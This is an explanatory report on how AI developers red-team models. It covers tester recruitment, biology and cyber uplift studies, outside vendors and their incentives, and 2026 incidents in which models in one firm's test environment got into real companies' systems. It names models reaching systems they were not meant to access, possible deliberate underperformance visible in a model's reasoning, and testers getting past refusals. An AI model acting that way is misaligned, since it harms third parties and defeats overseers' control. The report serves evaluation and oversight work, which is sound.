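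### More than 100 testers for GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024, exploring what the model could do, looking for new risks and attacking its safeguards. They concentrated on its ability to hold a spoken conversation.

| Phase | Testers | Model | How they used it |
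|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development | Single questions through an internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Single questions and longer conversations through an internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Candidates for release, with better safeguards | Longer conversations through an internal tool |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Live conversations in the iPhone app |

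The four phases had 170 places, so unless well over 100 people took part, many must have joined more than one phase. Starting with a small group makes sense because a few people can find the obvious faults in a rough version before a larger group tests the final candidates. The fourth phase, like Microsoft's second round on Bing Chat, gave testers something close to a customer's experience.

OpenAI lists the same 26 fields for these testers, in the same order, as in its call for the Network, so it may have recruited many of them through the Network. The fields are self-reported, and the list does not give the number of testers in each, so the team could have had ten experienced chemists or one chemistry student. Even with 100 testers, each naming one field, the average would be only about four per field.

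### How OpenAI puts a team together

The white paper by Ahmad and colleagues, published three months after the GPT-4o card, describes how OpenAI assembles such teams. The process begins with a *threat model*, a structured analysis of what could go wrong, who might cause it and whom it would harm. For the pharmacy's chatbot, the threats might include a patient who misunderstands a dose and a criminal who wants to drug someone. OpenAI's staff identify threats from early test results, past problems with harmful content and the ways they expect people to use the model.

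OpenAI then chooses people based on the threats. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it needed people who understood misleading images and biased portrayals. A team's ideal mix of ages, genders, education, locations and languages also depends on the product. If a reliable benchmark already covers a subject, OpenAI may use it instead of human testers.

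After choosing the testers, OpenAI staff decide which version of the model to give them and write their instructions. Testers looking for unknown risks often receive open-ended instructions. In more structured tests, OpenAI may specify the subjects, the threats and the format for reporting results. Direct programming access lets technically skilled testers send many prompts automatically, while the ordinary app shows testers what a customer would see. Testers usually record each exchange, the type of harm and its severity, and may explain how they judged the severity.

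Staff must determine whether each reported example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. They can then turn the findings into automated tests. For example, the GPT-4o testers' varied accents helped OpenAI create tests of whether the model worked equally well for different speakers. GPT-4's testers found that it could encode and decode text, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could encode a message for another to read.

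On paper, this procedure addresses Labenz's complaint about poor guidance, but it does less about the bias in which risks get tested. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's staff generally set the first priorities, because they see the early results and know how they built the model. Outside experts can add to the list, but only after OpenAI has chosen them based on those priorities. The company may therefore not invite an expert who would have thought of a risk its staff missed.

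The procedure also does not specify what happens when testers find something serious. In 2022, Labenz asked OpenAI whether it had set any conditions for releasing GPT-4, and the company would not tell him. Ahmad and colleagues accept that red teaming needs thresholds from outside the company and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks they discover.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the most capable model the company had broadly released by September of that year. Four private organisations tried to get past the model's safeguards, using both human expertise and automated methods. OpenAI explains that they had worked on several earlier releases, which gave them time to learn its policies and improve their attacks. Members of the Network who worked five hours a year could hardly have done the same. Unlike ordinary users, the four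 organisations could also find out which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack.

OpenAI discloses much less about the people who did this work. Its account of the testing does not name the four organisations or state how many testers they used, what those testers specialised in or how long they spent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short public summary, mentions external testing and human red teaming but names no testers. The system card names three other outside evaluators: SecureBio for biology, Irregular for cybersecurity and Gray Swan for prompt injection. OpenAI reports detailed scores for these evaluations but not how many people were involved.

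Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gives specific figures for other kinds of help. It surveyed 14 outside experts when setting thresholds for its new biology tests, and 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders attended a two-day workshop on possible threats. It also estimates that one part of its automated red teaming took 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The number of testers and the hours they worked would be of little use to an attacker, though there may be good reasons not to name a testing firm.

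The four organisations found no attack that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious breach of the safeguards, and those figures would help readers judge how thorough the search was. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues had suggested that developers might disclose their testers' backgrounds and areas of focus. OpenAI disclosed this information, at least in outline, for GPT-4's testers.

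## What do biology and cyber specialists add?

Unlike most crowdworkers, a chemist such as Andrew White can tell whether a model has described a working poison or given a plausible but wrong answer. Specialists also know which steps of a task are hard. A laboratory procedure may have thirty steps that any textbook covers and one that almost everyone gets wrong at the first attempt. A model that explains only the thirty has added little, even if the transcript alarms a non-specialist. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) points out that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. Anthropic and its biosecurity experts therefore began by working out which information was dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be.

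But a specialist can't act as a beginner, and the question is often how much *uplift* a model gives beginners, meaning how much better they do a harmful task with it than with other resources, such as the internet. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a 2025 model that could browse the web and operate software, classes a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. A virologist testing such a model asks better questions than a novice would, rejects wrong answers and fills gaps from memory. Similarly, a pharmacist can tell that a chatbot has given the wrong dose, but not whether a tired parent would have noticed.

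Researchers have tried three ways round this problem in biology:

| Design | Who does the task | Compared with | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert probing | Specialists using the model | Whatever the specialists know of other resources | The specialists' own opinion |
| Planning exercise | Teams or individuals who write plans or answers | Similar people with only the internet | Specialists who mark the writing |
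| Laboratory trial | Novices doing practical work | Similar novices with only the internet | Measurements of what they produced |

### Asking experts to probe the model

In an early example of expert probing, Anthropic spent 150 hours with biosecurity specialists in 2023. The specialists used a private version of the model without the monitoring that covered the public one, and they learned how to get past its refusals. They found that it sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, though such answers were infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas they studied.

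Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone. It thought the effect was "likely small today" but growing, and that real risks might arrive within two to three years. It left an experiment measuring the speed-up against a search engine for future work, so the comparison relied on the experts' sense of what the internet offers. Anthropic withheld the details because it considered them too sensitive to publish.

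OpenAI later made this kind of judgement more systematic. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it invited panels of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The ChatGPT agent panel had seven members, who spent three to five hours each. They rated the model's success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. It did best when they asked for information or advice, and worse when it had to operate software itself.

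The panel thought that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would gain the most, because they already had laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate would still lack practical skills. The model also gave wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. Only people who have done such work could estimate these losses, and that estimate is probably the panel's most useful contribution. The panel's score for a novice is much weaker evidence, because no novice took part.

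Experts also reach different conclusions, though they may be answering different questions. Two virologists from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that has tested several OpenAI models, spent about ten hours with ChatGPT agent and thought it gave a clearer path to harm than earlier models. Specialists from Signature Science, a national security research organisation, asked whether the model could help design a new biological threat. They found that it summarised published work well but did not find significant uplift beyond existing resources. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* likewise describes its experts' conclusions about Claude 3.7 Sonnet as mixed.

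OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability even though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. This was a reasonable precaution, since waiting for proof could have done much more harm than adding safeguards too early. But the classification is not a finding that novices gain uplift.

### Planning exercises

A controlled comparison needs people who do the task without the model. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND, an American research institute, asked teams of three to plan a fictional biological attack. The main comparison involved 12 teams across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Mouton and colleagues suggested that each team include a strategist,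 someone with experience in biology and someone used to language models.

Four biology specialists and four security specialists marked the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). For each plan, the judge with the lowest mark explained it first, then the judge with the highest, and after the discussion everyone could change their marks. Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of expertise in a viability score:

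viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a viability score of 2.37, the geometric mean of the two. An ordinary average would have been 2.88. The geometric mean penalises uneven plans, which makes sense because good logistics can't make up for biology that doesn't work.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan reached the satisfactory range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning such an attack.

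The data do not support such a firm conclusion. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the study could easily have missed a half-point improvement in the plans. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to searching the internet. Their scores therefore reflect the model's safeguards as much as its knowledge.

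Three extra teams got very different results depending on their members' backgrounds. Two had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and even with a model they produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans. The third, whose members were skilled at getting past safeguards, produced the best plan, with a score of 5.24. The chat logs and interviews suggested that this team did well by reading academic papers carefully, so its score is weak evidence that expert prompting brings out dangerous help. Only four judges scored the plan, and they skipped the discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With a typical reduction, the plan would not have ranked first.

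Mouton and colleagues suspected that differences between teams had a much larger effect than access to a model. With just four internet-only teams, one unusual team can shift the baseline. One of the four spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with more participants, who worked as individuals instead of in teams. They were 50 biologists, all with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions written by Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. A Gryphon virologist marked the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert confirmed the marks.

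On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although a single test of total accuracy would have reached significance. OpenAI also objected to relying on significance at all, because the usual tests guard against false alarms, and in testing for dangerous capabilities a missed danger may do far more harm. This is a good objection. The students' gain is still small, but a lack of statistical significance doesn't show that the model is safe.

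The trial can't show whether experts gain more from a model than beginners do, because the biologists and the students used different versions of GPT-4. Only the biologists had a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students had the standard version, and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. OpenAI restricted the unguarded version for security reasons, so the biologists worked under supervision at a secure site, without their phones. The students also weren't very close to beginners, since their median age was 25 and they were more experienced than OpenAI had expected.

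Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating the RAND and OpenAI findings as conclusive. Both projects were also limited to written work, so neither could test whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses "real uplift" to mean an improvement in what an unskilled person can do in a laboratory, as opposed to what they can describe. Measuring it takes months and a working laboratory, which is why early studies had ten participants or fewer.

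*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

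Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people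 had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, it makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely.

Records of participants' work help explain the result. In a task that required them to assemble DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models placed their first orders for materials sooner, but their orders were correct no more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a sample. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or to know what to ask next. They also consider whether four hours of training in using language models was too little for participants to learn to use them well. The trial's results don't show which of these explanations is right.

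### From an alarmed expert to a capable novice

Specialists who probe a model mainly establish that an alarming answer is correct. The answer gives a novice uplift only if the novice can also get it, recognise that it is correct and put it into practice, and would have been unlikely to find it elsewhere.

Experts may overestimate what a model adds because they don't realise how much is already public. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information it found online, and noted that bioterrorism was still rare. It thought a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to be stopping people than a lack of information.

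Hong and colleagues tested specialists' predictions more directly. In a companion survey, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) forecast that 27% of novices with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model, but the trial is less decisive about relative uplift. They expected models to make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial's margin of error for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Specialists may therefore have been roughly right about the ratio, though the trial gives no positive evidence that they were.

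Results from computer-based tests are much closer to what an alarmed expert would predict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts without models on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, so this does not show that the novices had caught up with them in general.

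Both groups of researchers tested models from about the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't be the main reason their results differ. The tasks are a more likely explanation. On a written test, a novice who gets a correct answer from the model is almost done, but in a laboratory the novice still has to choose materials, handle them properly and notice when something has gone wrong.

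So an expert's alarm is fairly good evidence that a model could help a novice answer difficult questions, but poor evidence that the novice could do the practical work. A specialist's judgment that a model's answers are useless may be stronger evidence about novices, because they would be even less able to correct the answers. This holds only if the specialist knows how to use the model. Labenz thought the GPT-4 testers often didn't, and Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

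### How long a null result lasts

Developers and policymakers would be wrong to treat a finding of no uplift on one model as reassurance about the next. Mouton and colleagues warned against this. They had not measured how far the 2023 models fell short of being useful, so they could not say how much improvement would make a later model useful.

Models have since improved a great deal on the relevant benchmarks, so the null results from GPT-4's time are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reports that the model scored 41.4% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Human experts scored 22.6%, even though SecureBio tailored the selection of questions to each expert. SecureBio later tested an unreleased model that beat every other model it had tried on the same benchmark. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found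 in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could take the first steps in using specialised biological tools, which might reduce the expertise a person needs.

The 2025 laboratory trial is more relevant, but its paper warns that the trial may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The paper mentions newer systems, trained specially for biology, that make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences. Such errors held back the model group in the DNA task, so this improvement could matter a lot.

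However, a higher benchmark score does not show that uplift has risen. In 2025, models already beat experts on written tests but made little visible difference to how many novices finished the laboratory work. Evaluators need to know which obstacle stopped the novices and whether the new model removes it. Reliable advice about materials might remove one, but more knowledge of virology might not help a clumsy beginner. Specialists can judge this well because they know from experience where the work goes wrong.

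### Why cyber specialists do a different job

In cybersecurity, a computer can often check whether an attack has worked. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, evaluators hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. The model succeeds if it returns that text, so nobody has to judge whether its explanation is plausible. Evaluators can also repeat the test easily. OpenAI gives a model 12 attempts at each challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt works. Running an eight-week biology experiment 12 times, one after another, would take nearly two years.

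Cyber evaluations also depend less on novice participants than biology evaluations do. An agent can run a cyberattack by itself, so evaluators can test the model without recruiting people to use it, whereas in biology somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

Specialists mostly contribute before and after such a test. OpenAI's in-house cybersecurity expert sorted more than 100 public challenges into high-school, university and professional levels. In 2025 OpenAI replaced many of the challenges, dropping those that were trivial or did not test useful skills, and models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower on the new set. The specialists' choice of questions caused the drop, so comparing scores from before and after the change would wrongly suggest that the models had become less capable.

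After a test, specialists judge how much the model's successes matter. GPT-5 solved 25 of the 36 challenges it was given by Pattern Labs, a security company. That total means little without the company's difficulty ratings. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. A program could count the solved challenges, but reaching that conclusion required people who knew what real attackers find difficult.

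Automatic scoring can also credit a model with more skill than it showed. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, ChatGPT agent reached an intermediate goal more often than other models had. OpenAI thought the agent had probably guessed the answer by trying many possibilities, without breaking into the system that held it. Someone had to look beyond the score to see this. OpenAI also left some important steps out of the automatic scoring because a program could not reliably detect them.

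In the test on a simulated network described earlier, the UK AI Security Institute could easily raise the models' token budget tenfold, whereas repeating a laboratory trial on ten times the budget would be a major undertaking. But specialists still have to judge how much a real attacker would spend and how closely a simulated network resembles one that people are defending, because no automatic score can measure either.

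### A shortage of specialists

These projects used few experts. Eight people marked RAND's plans, and seven probed ChatGPT agent. Each new test written by experts also takes time from working scientists. For one of the GPT-5 biology tests, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down procedures they had used themselves and then add realistic mistakes. This produced 52 procedures and 156 questions, and OpenAI needed 12 more PhDs to measure how well humans could answer them.

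Security requirements further reduce the supply of specialists. OpenAI's 2024 trial accepted only American citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check. OpenAI kept the number of participants low because every repetition would expose more people to dangerous information, but a larger sample would have made the results easier to interpret.

Some of the most relevant knowledge may also be classified. Mouton and colleagues did not use classified information or rely on anyone's security clearance, although others had argued that national security testing needed researchers with clearance. This made their study easier to publish but limited their teams and judges to public knowledge about biological weapons. Developers can reach some people with restricted knowledge through governments. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists government bodies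 and national laboratories among its collaborators.

The same few organisations appear repeatedly in this work. Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions for OpenAI's 2024 trial, trained the participants and marked their answers, and it helped to write two of the question sets in the ChatGPT agent system card. SecureBio wrote the virology benchmark, tested both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 for OpenAI, and has staff among Zhang's co-authors. A senior author of the laboratory trial works at METR, and one of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models. The funders had no authority over the trial's design, and none of these links proves bias. A shared mistake is a greater danger than bias. If Gryphon's specialists misjudged which steps are hard, for example, the same error could affect both the 2024 trial and the later system cards, and the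 results would seem to confirm each other.

Better models make the shortage worse. If a model outscores most virologists on practical questions, a virologist who disagrees with it may be the one who is wrong. Zhang and colleagues think even experts are becoming unable to evaluate models reliably. That view seems too pessimistic for work that someone can check in a laboratory, but the problem is serious for panels that judge answers only by reading them. A developer may then need a leading authority on a narrow technique, and there may be only a handful in the world.

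Developers have begun to use models to grade answers, to save experts' time. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tried this on instructions for common laboratory procedures and concluded that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study. OpenAI was already using one of its o1 models to grade long answers about biological threats. To validate the grades, it checked their agreement with one trusted biosecurity expert.

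## What changes when an outside organisation does the testing?

Few AI developers employ enough virologists, hackers and inventive writers to test every model, so they give much of the work to other organisations. An organisation can bring a trained team, its own methods and test equipment that no individual would own. But it also has to pay wages and win future contracts, and the developer may never deal directly with the people who write the attacks. In 2026, models from four developers got into real companies' systems during tests run with the same security firm, and the companies involved gave different accounts of who was at fault.

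### Four kinds of supplier

| Supplier | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What the developer gets | Can the developer switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour firms (Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor) | The developer | Mostly the developer | Attacks, ratings and other data, or people's time | Easily |
| Specialist security firms (Irregular, Gray Swan) | The developer | The developer picks the model and the risk; the firm designs much of the test | Scores, successful attacks and a report | Yes, but it may lose comparisons with earlier models |
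| Research evaluators, mostly non-profit (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio) | Donors, the developer or both | Largely the evaluator, within the access it gets | A judgement about a capability or risk | It can withhold access from one and invite another |
| Government institutes (UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI) | Taxpayers | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Reports of flaws and assessments of risk | It can leave a voluntary agreement, but no private firm has the same access to government expertise |

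Labour firms mainly supply people. Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished in January 2026, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the work the article describes is general data labelling, such as captioning videos or criticising a model's attempts at news writing. That work doesn't involve trying to make a model misbehave, so the 30,000 figure is a poor guide to how many red teamers Mercor has. Scale AI, which started out labelling text and images, now sells red teaming too.

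Clients can leave a labour firm quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI was relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor. Forbes had already reported that OpenAI had been winding down its work with Scale for months, so the Meta deal was probably not the only reason. OpenAI was ending the work even though Scale had been recruiting better-paid contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees.

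Specialist firms also bring their own test environments. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get in attacking them. It usually runs an older model through the same tests for comparison, so a developer that switched firms might have to start that comparison again. Irregular was still called Pattern Labs when it tested GPT-5. It raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

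Research evaluators have more say over method. OpenAI uses the term "independent evaluation" for open-ended work in which an outside team applies its own methods to reach a conclusion about a capability. For GPT-5, this included METR's estimate of the length of tasks the model could complete and SecureBio's virology test. Several evaluators could also read the model's written reasoning, which may reveal that the model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI still decided who got access, when they got it and which versions they saw.

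Government institutes can stay involved between releases. The UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 that summer. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. Criminals would not have this access, so a successful attack shows that a flaw existed, but not that an outsider would have found it.

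In July 2025, CAISI, the American institute, tested the security of ChatGPT agent and found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. It changed its mind only after its specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents combined their methods, and an expert in just one of those fields might have stopped too early. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

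### Recruitment and pay

Job notices give some idea of what contractors earn for red teaming itself. July AI (2025), a San Francisco start-up, wanted storytellers to write attacks, and an undated notice from the company offered similar work at a higher top rate. Trajectory Labs wanted someone to test a leading laboratory's unreleased products. Alignerr's *AI Red Team Tester* and Claru's *LLM Jailbreak Red Teamer* (2026) advertised remote work for people who could find and document weaknesses. Listiller's *Technical Writers Needed (Remote)* advertised an entry-level post.

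| Notice | Advertised pay per hour | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Listiller, undated | $29.50 | At least 30 hours a week |
| July AI, October 2025 | $30 to $50 | 10 to 40 hours a week until November; US citizens only |
| July AI, undated | $30 to $70 | 15 to 40 hours a week for four to eight weeks; US citizens only |
| Trajectory Labs, November 2025 | $50 to $80 | Full time for two months |
| Alignerr, undated | $40 to $120 | 10 to 40 hours a week |
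| Claru, July 2026 | $55 to $100 | Remote |

All of these rates are well above the $15 to $19 an hour that Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers could make in 2022, but only the top Alignerr and Claru rates reach the $100 or so an hour that OpenAI paid the experts who red-teamed GPT-4. Hourly rates are also a poor guide to income when contracts are this short. Under July AI's undated terms, a contractor could earn between $1,800 and $22,400 for the whole job.

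July AI and Listiller sought good writers, not chemists or security specialists. That makes sense for testing whether a model will produce hateful or deceptive text, but these recruits may be no better than the 2022 crowdworkers at judging a technical answer. If a developer reports only that a vendor's "red teamers" tested its model, readers can't tell what skills those testers had.

Several companies may separate a tester from the developer. HireArt's *AI Red Teaming Generalist* listing has the same job title as the Listiller notice, and its $61,360 salary equals $29.50 an hour for 52 forty-hour weeks, so the two probably advertise the same job. HireArt was recruiting for an unnamed "global leader in AI development".

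More is known about how labour firms recruit for general data work. An AI interviews Mercor's applicants by video, and those hired must install software that tracks their time. Mercor's advertised hourly pay ranged from up to $45 for a video editor to up to $250 for a dermatologist. Laura Kittel, an academic, thought her contract would give a client rights to her past and future papers. When she tried to change it, an AI assistant called Melvin replied that she couldn't. Mercor says the clause covers only material that workers choose to use on a project.

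This kind of work can also end suddenly. In 2025 Google laid off more than 200 contractors working on its AI products. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, some were told that the project was winding down, but others believed they were laid off for complaining about pay and conditions. A red-teaming project run this way would lose its most practised attackers each time it laid people off.

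### Contractors who use AI to do the work

In September 2026, contractors on OpenAI projects told the news site 404 Media that colleagues had been fired for using AI. They did general data labelling, mostly rating ChatGPT's replies. Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) relays the report, including an internal document showing that a single project could have more than 10,000 contractors. One anonymous contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught, but nobody has published a rate. Mercor has also caught some of its contractors using AI.

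Supervisors had to spot cheating contractors by eye. They were not allowed to use AI detection tools, which their instructions described as unreliable, so they looked for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and unusually fast work. They were also not allowed to tell contractors what had made them suspicious. A careful cheat could probably avoid detection, and supervisors might wrongly suspect an honest contractor with a repetitive style.

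None of this shows that contractors have faked red-teaming data, but labour firms sell both kinds of work and the temptation is similar. July AI told applicants that they would use their craft "in ways AI can't replace". A developer pays extra for human attacks because people adapt to what the model does and think of things an automated attacker would miss. If the contractor gets a chatbot to write the attacks, the developer has paid human rates for automated red teaming. It may also wrongly conclude that its model can withstand inventive people, when only another model has attacked it. If the contractor asks a chatbot whether an attack succeeded, the chatbot may overlook the same dangers as the model under test.

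### Why repeat business matters

Most outside testers get something from the company they are testing, which creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI's assurance that no payment depends on the results addresses the crudest form of this conflict, in which a tester earns more for a favourable report. The prospect of further work is harder to deal with. Suppose the pharmacy chain pays a testing firm $20,000 for each version of its chatbot, whatever the result, and plans five more versions. The firm would keep its $20,000 after a harsh report on the first version, but it might lose the $100,000 it could earn from testing the other five.

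Whether an outside tester becomes lenient depends on what the client wants. A client that wants to find flaws before its customers do will drop a firm that never finds any. A client that mainly wants a report to show to a regulator may prefer a firm that causes less trouble. AI developers want both, and the pressure to be lenient is probably greatest just before a launch, when a serious finding could cause a delay.

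Some outside testers, including METR, decline payment from developers. Those that evaluate unreleased models still depend on developers to keep providing them. Publicly funded testers have the same problem as long as their agreements with developers are voluntary.

Specialist firms can also answer the charge of leniency by pointing out that they have several clients. Irregular has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so no one developer can easily dictate its findings, and being caught softening a report for one would damage its business with the others. Long relationships also make testers better at the job, as OpenAI argued about the four organisations that attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. These are good replies, but when competing developers all use one firm, its mistakes affect all of them.

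A testing vendor may also have a reason to exaggerate the danger, because it benefits when customers believe that untested models are dangerous. Its published results therefore need as much scrutiny as a developer's.

### A method published by a seller

Publishing a method lets buyers see what they are paying for. In November 2026 Scale AI, which sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, described how it tests whether models will help with cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) begins with the problem that defenders and criminals often ask for the same tools.

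Their graders therefore give each conversation two scores. They first judge how harmful the request was, without looking at the model's answer, because a harmless answer can make a harmful request seem harmless too. They then judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. Giving someone a working scanning tool counts as a medium failure if they asked to check their own code, but as a critical one if they named a target. Graders also mark a model down for refusing legitimate requests, which they test by writing four requests on the same topic, each riskier than the last.

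This method is sensible, and more precise than the 0-to-4 scale that Anthropic's crowdworkers used, but the published results cover only part of it. In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models, and another language model judged the answers. The worst performer, a model whose files anyone can download, gave an actionable, offensive answer to 44% of the prompts. Every model whose developer keeps its files private stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

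Each test was a single message. Oathout and colleagues warn that attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, and they recommend testing models as agents that write and run code. A model could do well on the 1,849 prompts and badly on split requests or agent tasks. The violation rate also doesn't measure excessive refusal, so a model that refused everything would score 0% while failing by Scale's own standard. The gap between 44% and 1% is still good evidence of a difference on direct requests. The violation rate is weaker evidence for choosing between models with similar scores, because the wording of the prompts or the choice of judge could change their order.

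### The tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. All three involved capture-the-flag challenges in an environment that Irregular ran. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

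Similar disclosures followed from three other developers:

| Developer | What happened in tests with Irregular | How the developer learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three models got into the systems of three organisations, from April | Its own review, on 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | A model broke into a real website, mistaking it for the target | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
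| Meta | A model broke into an outside company's service | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Google | A model got into the systems of three companies in May | Irregular told it at the end of July | 18 September |

Adding up the companies in the table could count some twice, because Irregular says models from several clients attacked the same real website. Irregular had invented a company as the target and didn't realise that the invented company's name matched a real web address.

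Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, two days before Irregular told OpenAI. Anthropic, the client, found the fault in its supplier's environment about three months after the first incident, and only because another developer's accident had prompted it to look. The two victims Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed anything either.

### Who was responsible

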